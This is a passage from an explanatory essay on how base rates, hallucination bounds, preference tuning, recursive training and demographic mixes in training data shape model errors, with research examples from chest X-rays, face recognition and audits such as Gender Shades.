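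The base rate comes from the wrong population. People who want letters counted don't have lists of 30 five times as often as lists of 29, so the model has the same problem as the clinic that used the screening programme's software. Correcting false statements in the training text or adding more text of the same kind would not help, because 30 would still be more common than 29. A model that counts better would make less of this error, because strong evidence outweighs the base rate, so results for GPT-4 may not hold for newer models.

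McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare answers are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. They also do not claim that a network calculates the two factors separately. They expect rare questions to cause trouble too, because the model has had fewer examples to learn from. Online, for instance, shifting letters by 13 places, which people do to hide puzzle hints, is about 60 times as common as shifting them by two, although the two are equally hard. But the researchers expect the wording of a question to matter less than the frequency of its answer. Unfamiliar wording is a problem only when the model needs to have learned something about those particular words, whereas the frequency of the answer matters whenever the model is uncertain. A patient who describes a rare disease in an uncommon dialect could face both problems.

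### Facts that appear only once

A better model can learn the rule for counting, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls such information arbitrary facts and proves that a base model's error rate on them must be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that did not include questions or the answer "I don't know".

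Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they can be used to estimate how many facts are missing from it. The method comes from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species exactly once, there are probably many more still to see, and the share of sightings that were the only one of their species is a good estimate of the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species. A model could memorize every birthday in its training data, as it should under Feldman's theory, and still be wrong about the people whose birthdays were not there.

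The proof works by turning the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, and no pattern separates them, so the classifier will often fail on people missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. For arbitrary facts, the full bound is:

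error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second is also about half a point with a billion examples but 90 points with 10,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful for small data sets.

The last correction, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often statements to which the model gives a high probability appear in its output and how often they appear in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if raising or lowering all those high probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, training would normally make that change.

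The proof assumes that every statement in the training data is true. More data would help if it contained the missing facts, but these are mostly about people who are rarely written about, so new text is likely to leave them out too. Einstein's birthday, for example, appears many times, while somebody else's may appear only in an obituary.

A system can avoid such errors. A program that looked up birthdays in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never invent one, but it would predict ordinary text poorly. Later training can make a model more likely to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this answer, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for it. A model that always guesses will score higher on them, and its best guess is the most probable answer. For an obscure case, that will often be whatever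 is common among similar cases. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

### How preference tuning exaggerates a majority

Preference tuning can make a model give one answer almost every time, even when most raters like it only slightly better than the alternative. To see why, suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of raters prefer A.

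Developers begin by fitting a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The standard method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other, and the gap that fits the raters' choices best is

score of A − score of B = ln(p/(1 − p))

The developers then adjust the language model to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The size of the penalty is β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A higher β therefore means a stronger pull towards the original model. As Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, explain, without this penalty the model could earn the best possible score by always giving the same top-scoring answer, even if others scored equally well. With the penalty, the best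 solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β). Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

tuned odds of A = original odds of A × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

This agrees with the proof in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which gives the solution as each answer's original probability multiplied by p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. For B the share is 1 − p, so dividing one expression by the other gives the formula above. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, because that method has the same best solution.

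Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer A, the raters' odds are 1.5 to 1. A β of 0.1 raises this to the tenth power, which is about 58 to 1. Here is the probability that the tuned model gives A if the original model gave both answers equal odds:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
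| 55% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The original model has little influence. If it gave A a probability of 10%, 60% of raters preferred A, and β was 0.1, the tuned model would still give A a probability of about 86%.

When β is 1, the tuned model gives answers in the same proportions as raters prefer them, if the original model was equally likely to give each one. Developers can't just choose that value, because a high β also keeps the model close to the original, which is worse at answering questions. β controls both how varied the answers are and how far tuning can change them. Slocum and colleagues propose an objective that separates the two.

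Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the exaggeration, because it comes from the formula and occurs even when p is exactly right. The exaggeration also makes sampling bias among the raters much more damaging. Suppose 52% of the public prefer A, but only 45% of the raters do. With equal starting odds and a β of 0.1, a model trained on a representative panel would give A 69% of the time, and one trained on the actual panel would give it 12% of the time, so a sampling error of seven points becomes a difference of 57.

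The same thing happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey asking how best to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Their general formula raises each answer's share of first choices to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1 and the original model gave all four answers equal probability, the tuned model would choose the minimum wage 99.996% of the time. The winning answer doesn't need majority support. With shares of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the model would choose the most popular answer about 75% of the time.

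Exaggerating the majority is sometimes useful. In one of the best-known collections of preference data, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If one rater in five misread a medical answer, the tuned model should ignore that rater. But p is the same whether the dissenters made a mistake or hold a different view, so the method treats a minority opinion as noise.

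The formula also describes a best solution that real training may not reach. Developers often stop training early, and a reward model's training data rarely include hundreds of people's comparisons of the same two answers, so the model has to estimate p from other comparisons. Its scores for unusual questions may be badly wrong. The table's figures are therefore better evidence of which way preference tuning pushes a model than of the probabilities a particular chatbot will give.

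### Raters prefer familiar text

When raters are evenly split, the formula multiplies the odds by 1, so the original probabilities don't change. The formula therefore can't by itself explain why tuned models also favour one answer when people have no obvious reason to prefer it. Lanchantin and colleagues asked a tuned Llama model to invent 10,000 random people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when tuned models chose from options that should have been equally likely, more than 94% of the responses were the same option. The paper traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

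Training may favour common answers partly because human raters tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency typicality bias. It models a rater's score as the real usefulness of an answer plus α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under a base model. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful answers scores higher.

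To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

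The effect on any single comparison was moderate. In the matched pairs, being one standard deviation more typical than its rival multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47, so the more typical answer would win about 59% of the time.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader test of five smaller base models on four collections of preference data. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one collection. Even the matched pairs may not isolate a preference for familiarity, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give clearer writing a higher probability.

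If typicality bias is real, preference tuning amplifies it. Among equally useful answers, optimal tuning raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the clinic sentence, the original model gave "car" 90%, "bus" 9% and "boat" 1%. An exponent of 2 would change these to about 99%, 1% and 0.01%. Islanders who need a boat could therefore almost disappear from a model's answers, even if no rater objected to boats.

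The size of the exponent depends on the length of the answer, because the researchers measured typicality as an average per word or piece of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-word answer but only about 1.06 for a 100-word answer. The measured bias is therefore large enough to explain a collapse onto one short answer, but it is a less convincing explanation for stories that all sound alike.

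The data set correctly records which answers the raters preferred, so more accurate records would not remove this bias. Raters with different reading habits might help, since what is familiar to one group may be strange to another.

Training a model to imitate example answers has no built-in tendency to favour the common answer. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by how often two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, two people's answers will match 52% of the time. If a model gives the majority answer 98% of the time, two of its answers will match about 96% of the time. They prove that a model trained on too few examples can vary either too little or too much, and that this error must disappear as its predictions approach the true distribution. When they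 trained four small models on survey answers and on solutions to programming problems, more examples moved the variety towards the human level, whether it began too low or too high.

This suggests that more examples from the right population can help when a model has learned too little from imitation, but that more comparisons from the same raters will not help when preference tuning has narrowed its answers. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge the second point in their review of earlier work.

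### Retraining on model output

Rare cases can also vanish through chance alone. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models that each learn from the previous one's output. In their simplest case, every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Suppose a category makes up one in 1,000 cases, and a model generates 1,000 examples to train its successor. The category should appear once on average, but it has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it is missing, the next model will give it a probability of zero, and it will never appear again.

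A category expected to appear three times in a sample has about a 5% chance of being absent, and one expected ten times has about a 0.005% chance. A category that appears in one round can still disappear in a later one, because its count changes at random each round. A category that starts with an expected count of one has about a 73% chance of being gone after five rounds and about an 84% chance after ten.

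None of these steps favours common categories on average. A rare category that survives tends to have grown, and this exactly balances the cases in which it disappears. But a category that disappears cannot return, so if the process continues for long enough, only one will remain. A category's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so one that starts at 1% has a 99% chance of vanishing.

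Larger samples slow this loss of rare cases, and an unlimited sample would stop it. Real models also introduce other errors, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly or its training may not find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on text generated by its predecessor. Later versions produced more of the text that the first model found highly probable, along with some strange text that the first model would almost never have produced. A model can therefore lose real rare cases and also invent false ones. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of chance, because the researchers generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations, which would favour common wording even in an unlimited sample.

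Performance deteriorated only slightly when researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. Later research has focused on whether the real data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. According to *Success Can Still Fail* (2026), that paper's proof that prediction error stays within a limit is for linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

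*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that, for numbers that follow a bell curve, the variance shrinks to zero if each round of data replaces the last. If developers keep all the data and add 100 new examples each round, the variance settles at an average of about 98% of its original value. Keeping the original records also preserves any rare category they contain, although its share of the data may fall.

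Filtering the generated data can undo this protection. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital that can't see other hospitals' records, so it checks generated records against its own patients and keeps the most similar ones, which biases the sample toward the patients it already has. They prove that, in the bell-curve model, this selection shrinks the variance to zero even when all the real data stay in the pool, because the real records become an ever smaller share of it. A filter based on data from the whole population could in theory avoid the problem, but the hospital has no such data.

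Preference tuning also worsens the starting point for later models, since most of the generated text that people publish comes from tuned models. Suppose a tuned model favours the answer of a 60% majority by 58 to 1, and the next base model learns these odds from its output. If developers then tune the new model with the same raters and a β of 0.1, the odds become about 3,300 to 1. A sample of 1,000 answers would probably contain no minority answers. This is an extreme case, because it assumes the new model learns about the question only from generated text.

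Adding fresh real data in every round lets a model relearn a category it has lost. If 5% of real cases are rare and each round includes 40 new ones, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will be rare. But a steady number of rare cases can hide a change in what they look like. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. After the last round, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had randomly altered some of the generated images between rounds. They explain that this pushed other items across the loose boundary of the "bag" category and scattered the typical bags,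 so counting bags alone would not have revealed the loss.

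## Experiments that change who is in the training data

In theory, a group's share of the training data should matter a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Researchers can test this by training several models that differ only in the mix of people in their training data. If results for women get worse when men's records replace some of the women's, the new mix must be the cause. Comparing existing systems can't establish this, because they usually differ in more than their training data.

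### Chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained neural networks to detect chest diseases from X-rays, using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women. The male and female sets contained the same number of images of each disease, so changing the mix did not change how common any disease was. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and confirmed the pattern with three network designs and two public collections of about 112,000 and 224,000 images.

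They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training data, its average AUC across all the diseases was significantly lower than with balanced data.

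Increasing the share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. A training set of only women has twice as many images of women as a balanced set of the same size, but the extra images did not detectably improve results for women. In this experiment, balancing the data helped the underrepresented sex without measurably worsening results for the other.

Petersen and colleagues point out that for some diseases, including pleural thickening (scarring of the lining around the lungs) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the network did worse on women than on men even when it had trained only on women. For these diseases, the gap was even larger with balanced data. No disease clearly showed the opposite pattern. Women's share of the data therefore affected how well the networks did on women, but it can't explain the whole gap between women and men.

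Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue, which hides part of the chest, may make these diseases harder to detect in women. They also describe other ways one group's records can be less informative. For example, ultrasound images of obese patients are lower in quality, and older patients more often have several illnesses at once. Some groups may also reach a hospital at a later stage of disease or be scanned on different equipment. Collecting more of the same images would not solve any of these problems.

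Errors in the labels can also make a model seem to diagnose one group less accurately than another when it doesn't. A program extracted the diagnoses in Larrazabal and colleagues' main collection from radiologists' reports, and Petersen and colleagues cite research that found many label errors in standard chest X-ray collections, most of all for the oldest patients. If 10% of a group's test labels are wrong at random, a model that diagnoses everyone in the group correctly will score only 90%.

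The effect of a group's share also depends on the kind of image. In the Alzheimer's study by Petersen and colleagues, the trends were weak but statistically significant, and replacing some of the men with women slightly helped both sexes. They note that male and female brains look more alike on a scan than male and female chests do on an X-ray, especially after software has aligned every brain to a common template. A network trained on brain scans can therefore apply more of what it learns from one sex to the other. They also cite a study of heart scans in which the racial mix of the training data consistently affected each racial group's results, but the mix of men and women had no such effect.

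### Balanced faces, unequal accuracy

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and accepts the pair as showing the same person if the score is above a threshold. A false match occurs when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photographs of the same person. Both errors are often more common for women, and many developers blamed this on training data with too few women.

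*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes two studies in which Albiero and colleagues tested that explanation. In the second, they trained networks on five sets of photographs, each with 22,500 people and 1.9 million images, and varied only the share of women. The table gives their results for White people in a collection of police mugshots. Each percentage is the share of same-person pairs that the network accepted when its threshold was set to accept one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

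| Women in training data | Men's pairs accepted | Women's pairs accepted | Men's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 |

As in the X-ray experiment, increasing the share of women in the training data improved results for women mainly while they were the minority. Raising their share from none to half added 2.5 points, while raising it from half to all added about 0.3. The gap between men and women was smallest when the data was 75% women, mostly because results for men got worse. Compared with balanced data, women gained 0.12 points and men lost 0.65. The network trained only on women also recognized women less well than the network trained only on men recognized men, so some of the gap must come from something other than the proportion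 of women and men in the training data.

Albiero and colleagues also balanced a larger collection by removing 37,000 of its 60,000 men. With the training objective that gave the best accuracy overall, this lowered accuracy for White women in the mugshots from 99.39% to 99.09%. No women had been removed, so the men's photographs had apparently been improving accuracy for women. With a simpler objective, the same change raised women's accuracy from 83% to 88% and men's from 92% to 95%. Removing data can therefore raise or lower accuracy for the same people, depending on the training objective.

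A later study by the same team found that the test photographs probably caused part of the gap. Women's hairstyles more often cover the ears and the sides of the face. In most of the mugshots of women, the face filled 25% to 45% of the image, compared with 45% to 70% for most men. The researchers masked the outer parts of every image, then paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed about the same area of face. Women's false non-match rate fell to the same level as men's or slightly below it among both White and African American people, even though the network was unchanged and had been trained on too few women. Women's false match rate remained higher, so hair explains the gap in only one of the two kinds of error.

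Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, ran a similar test with race. Their data set sorts people into four categories, which it calls African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They first trained networks on one category at a time and tested each network on all four. These are the percentages of pairs that their most accurate type of network judged correctly, where guessing would get 50%:

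| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

Training on Asian faces gave worse results for Asian faces than training on African or Caucasian ones. Gwilliam and colleagues found that the Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, which may have made them poorer examples to learn from. The result therefore doesn't show that Asian faces themselves are uninformative. A group's share of the training data counts every record equally, even though these records clearly differed in how useful they were.

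They then trained networks on 89 racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. With equal numbers from each of the four racial categories, accuracy ranged from 71.7% for African and Asian faces to 80.7% for Caucasian faces. When 30% of the people were African and the other categories had 23.3% each, accuracy for African faces rose to 73.0% and accuracy for Caucasian faces fell to 79.3%. The average stayed at 74.8%, but the variance between categories, their measure of bias, fell from 13.5 to 8.2.

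This is good evidence that equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy, but weak evidence for choosing 30%. The published results for the mixes don't include the spread across repeated runs, and very similar mixes gave different variances. For example, a mix with 28% African and 25% Indian faces had a variance of 12.2. Low variance is also a questionable goal by itself, since a model that is equally bad for everyone has a variance of zero.

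Gong, Liu and Jain (2020), in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, also found that accuracy differed between racial groups after they trained a standard network on race-balanced data. The data contained 1.3 million photographs, with 7,000 people from each of four groups. They also cite earlier research that found differences in face-matching programs that involve no training, so unbalanced training data can't have caused those differences.

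### Small medical data sets

Balancing has had less consistent results in studies that use tables of patient measurements instead of images. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, studied two public data sets. One records which of 299 heart-failure patients died, and the other records who had coronary artery disease. Women were the minority in both. To balance the sexes, the researchers used SMOTE, which creates synthetic patients by interpolating between real patients' measurements. They trained each model 100 times and averaged the results. The table shows the false negative rates for deaths in the first data set and disease in the second.

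| Data set and training data | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, original | 36% | 28% |
| Heart failure, balanced | 85% | 67% |
| Coronary disease, original | 25% | 13% |
| Coronary disease, balanced | 5% | 12% |

In coronary disease, balancing the data prevented most of the missed cases among women and barely changed the results for men. In heart failure, it made the models nearly useless for both sexes. Straw and colleagues suggest that the two conditions may differ, or that the signs of heart failure in women and men conflict when a model has to learn both. They acknowledge that synthetic patients contain no new information.

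Straw and Wu (2022) used a similar method in an earlier study of liver disease, *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, with 583 patient records from India, 142 of them women's. They compared four common types of model. Before balancing, every type missed a larger share of cases in women than in men. Afterwards, the gap fell from 21 percentage points to 13 with one type, rose from 24 to 29 with another, and stayed at about 20 with a third. With the fourth, a 3-point gap became a 5-point gap in women's favour.

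These studies can't separate the effect of women's share of the training data from other changes. Balancing also made the training sets larger, and in the liver study it changed the proportion of patients with the disease. In the original records, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had liver disease. In the balanced data the figures were 31% and 54%, because most of the synthetic women and all of the synthetic men were healthy. A model could therefore learn to treat being female as evidence against liver disease, which is the base-rate error from the first section. Straw and Wu also seem to have drawn their test patients from the enlarged data, which would mean that some of those patients were synthetic. Larrazabal and colleagues avoided the base-rate problem by giving both sexes the same number of images of each disease.

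Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, controlled for more of these differences but had few patients. They trained networks to outline the prostate on scans, a step doctors need to do before radiotherapy. They matched 32 Black and 32 White men by age and prostate size, and all the scans came from the same hospital and type of scanner. Each network trained on 24 men, of whom 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were Black.

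The researchers scored each outline mainly by its Dice coefficient, which is 1 if the outline matches the expert's perfectly and 0 if the two don't overlap. Black men had significantly lower scores than White men only when the training data included no Black men. For every 25 percentage points added to the Black share, White men's lead shrank by about 0.006. At that rate, going from no Black men to all Black men would narrow the gap by only about 0.024. On most measures both groups scored best with the balanced mix, so Black men scored better with 12 Black men in the training data than with 24. If this isn't chance, it suggests that variety helped, as it may have in the brain scans.

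With so few patients, these results could well be due to chance. The narrowing of the gap had a p-value of 0.041, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. They also trained a network on 385 public scans from patients of unknown race. Its median Dice score was 0.87 for Black men and 0.85 for White men. This difference was not statistically significant, so a gap that appears with 24 training patients may not appear with several hundred.

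### How many examples each group needs

If both a group's own records and other people's can reduce its error, a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many to collect from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the problem by extending the learning curve of Chen and colleagues, which had a single term for the number of records:

group's error ≈ σ²/(own examples)^p + τ²/(all examples)^q + δ

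The first term is the part of the error that only examples from the group can reduce, such as the error in learning a cut-off that applies only to that group. The second term shrinks with every new example, whichever group it comes from. δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the first two terms shrink as data is added. If σ is zero for every group, the mix of groups in the training data makes no difference to the error.

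Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and a developer can afford 1,000 records. To keep the arithmetic simple, let σ² be 10 and p be 1 for both groups, and ignore the other two terms, which don't depend on the mix.

| Minority records out of 1,000 | Minority's error | Majority's error | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 250 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
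| 500 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 750 | 1.3% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The average error is lowest when the minority makes up 25% of the records, two and a half times its share of the population. At 100 minority records, replacing one majority record with a minority one reduces the minority's contribution to the average error by about nine times as much as it increases the majority's, because the minority has so few records and the majority has so many. This advantage shrinks with each replacement and disappears at 250 minority records. Beyond that point, more minority records still help the minority but no longer reduce the average error. A developer who cares about the worst-off group would go on to 500. In this example, the average error at 500 is no higher than with proportional sampling.

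In general, Rolf and colleagues prove that each group's best share is proportional to (population share × σ²)^(1/(p + 1)). If two groups have the same σ, the smaller one's best share lies between its population share and one half. If the minority's σ² in the example were four times the majority's, its best share would rise from 25% to 40%. So even a developer who cares only about average error should usually overrepresent minorities, unless they are much easier to learn about than everyone else. The total budget doesn't affect the best share if p is the same for all groups.

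Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five data sets, covering photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. With the number of training examples fixed, the average error changed little across a wide range of mixes but rose steeply near some of the extremes. In the skin-lesion data, the error rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the examples. In the photographs, where the task was to tell things that fly from things that move on land, it rose when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80%. Even where the average barely changed, the errors of the separate groups could change considerably. A developer can therefore often improve a small group's results without losing accuracy overall, but will miss the opportunity by looking only at the average. Giving rare records more weight in training helped most when a group was very scarce, but it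 helped less than starting with a good mix.

When the researchers fitted the formula to these results, they found that data from other groups varied in how much it helped. Examples from younger patients barely helped the model judge older patients' skin lesions, but examples from older patients did help it judge younger patients' lesions. Adding more data from the same group could also bring rapidly diminishing returns. The fitted exponent for older patients was 0.20, so doubling their number would reduce the model's error on them by only about 13%.

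The fitted values were unstable, which limits their use for planning. In one test, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, this gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than equal or proportional sampling. But across ten different pilot samples, with a planned collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

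The formula also assumes that adding data never makes a model worse. In the skin-lesion data, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on the other images from 0.890 to 0.905. The study's images may have skewed the network's estimate of how common cancer was.

### When a group's share makes no difference

Collecting a pilot sample and training many models on it is expensive. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict whether the mix of groups in the training data would matter. They trained a model on a random part of a data set, then retrained its last layer on new examples. They varied one group's share of these examples from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the total number the same. The tasks included diagnosing chest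 X-rays, classifying skin lesions and detecting abusive comments.

The model did equally well on some groups, such as older patients in the X-ray data, whether those groups supplied all the new examples or none. But in the skin data, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when none of the new examples came from that source. Three common explanations didn't reliably predict which groups would benefit: that the group was scarce in the original training data, that the first model had done badly on it, and that it had an unusual ratio of positive to negative cases.

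A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally. Before it makes a decision, a neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers. If sick women and sick men produce similar lists, and healthy women and healthy men do too, a rule learned from one sex should work for the other. Alloula and colleagues measured the separation between groups by total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of lists have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, then changing the mix of examples used to train the last layer can change a group's accuracy by no more than

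2ε + the change in overall accuracy

With a distance of 0.02 and no change overall, a group's accuracy could move by at most 4 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker for larger distances. In a test with handwritten digits, the distance between digits under five and those over five was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 points. The practical case for the method therefore rests mainly on the experiments, where groups with greater separation were generally more sensitive to the mix. When the researchers trained a model in a way that reduced the separation by about 13%, its sensitivity also fell. This suggests that separation is a cause of sensitivity, though the sensitivity was small to begin with.

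These results differ from those of Larrazabal and colleagues' X-ray experiment, in which each sex's share clearly mattered. One difference between the experiments is that Alloula and colleagues' models had already trained on a random sample that included every group, so they had seen even a group that made up 0% of the new examples. When Alloula and colleagues instead trained whole networks from scratch, the effects went in the same direction but were up to ten times as large.

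In the older experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, the networks had previously trained only on ordinary photographs, not chest images. Developers now often start instead from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model already trained on a broad collection of data. Alloula and colleagues tried two such models for radiology, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the new examples by sex or race had little effect, while balancing them by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups by two or three percentage points. A hospital adapting one of these models might gain more from a wider range of images than from equal numbers of women and men. The experiment doesn't show whether the data used to train the original models needed to be balanced.

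All these experiments also depend on how researchers divide people into groups. Gwilliam and colleagues' data set puts everyone into one of four racial categories, sometimes regardless of how they describe themselves. In the prostate study, the hospital's records listed 60% of the Black men only as "Black". Alloula and colleagues warn that even if the balance between White and non-White patients makes no difference, ethnicity may still matter in ways that such a coarse division can't detect. Researchers can't vary the share of atypical individuals in the training data, because these people's unusual traits don't form a recorded group.

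## Audits of face recognition and health-care algorithms in use

Outside auditors can't vary a commercial product's training data, and developers rarely let them see it. Auditors therefore test the product on cases with known answers and count its mistakes in each group.

An audit like this can show how often a system makes errors, whom they affect and in which direction they go. If the system returns scores as well as decisions, auditors can also calculate how its decisions would change at other thresholds. They need enough people in each group, since a system that makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen members of a group could still have a true error rate of about 3% for that group.

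The cause of a gap in error rates is harder to establish than the gap itself. If a system misses 35% of ill women and 15% of ill men, the reason could be that it trained on too few women, that women's scans are less clear, or that the threshold suits men's scores better. Auditors can sometimes narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as the photographs, the algorithm or the threshold.

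### Gender Shades and its re-audit

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a photograph shows a woman or a man. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one commonly used test set and 86.2% of another. Such test sets can hide serious errors. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of the photographs, a 35% error rate among them adds less than two percentage points to the overall error rate.

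Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final skin ratings on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the lower three points as lighter and the upper three as darker. The table shows the percentage of each group that each service misclassified. Its last column comes from Raji and Buolamwini's August 2018 re-audit, reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

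| Service | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so an audit of men alone would have found no problem with skin colour. The audit included about 270 darker-skinned women, too many for chance to explain their results. Photo quality varied by country, but Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern in the South African photographs alone.

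All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions by the time of the re-audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from two companies it had not named, Amazon and Kairos, which misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. This suggests that public criticism prompted the named companies to act, although it is hard to be sure with only five companies.

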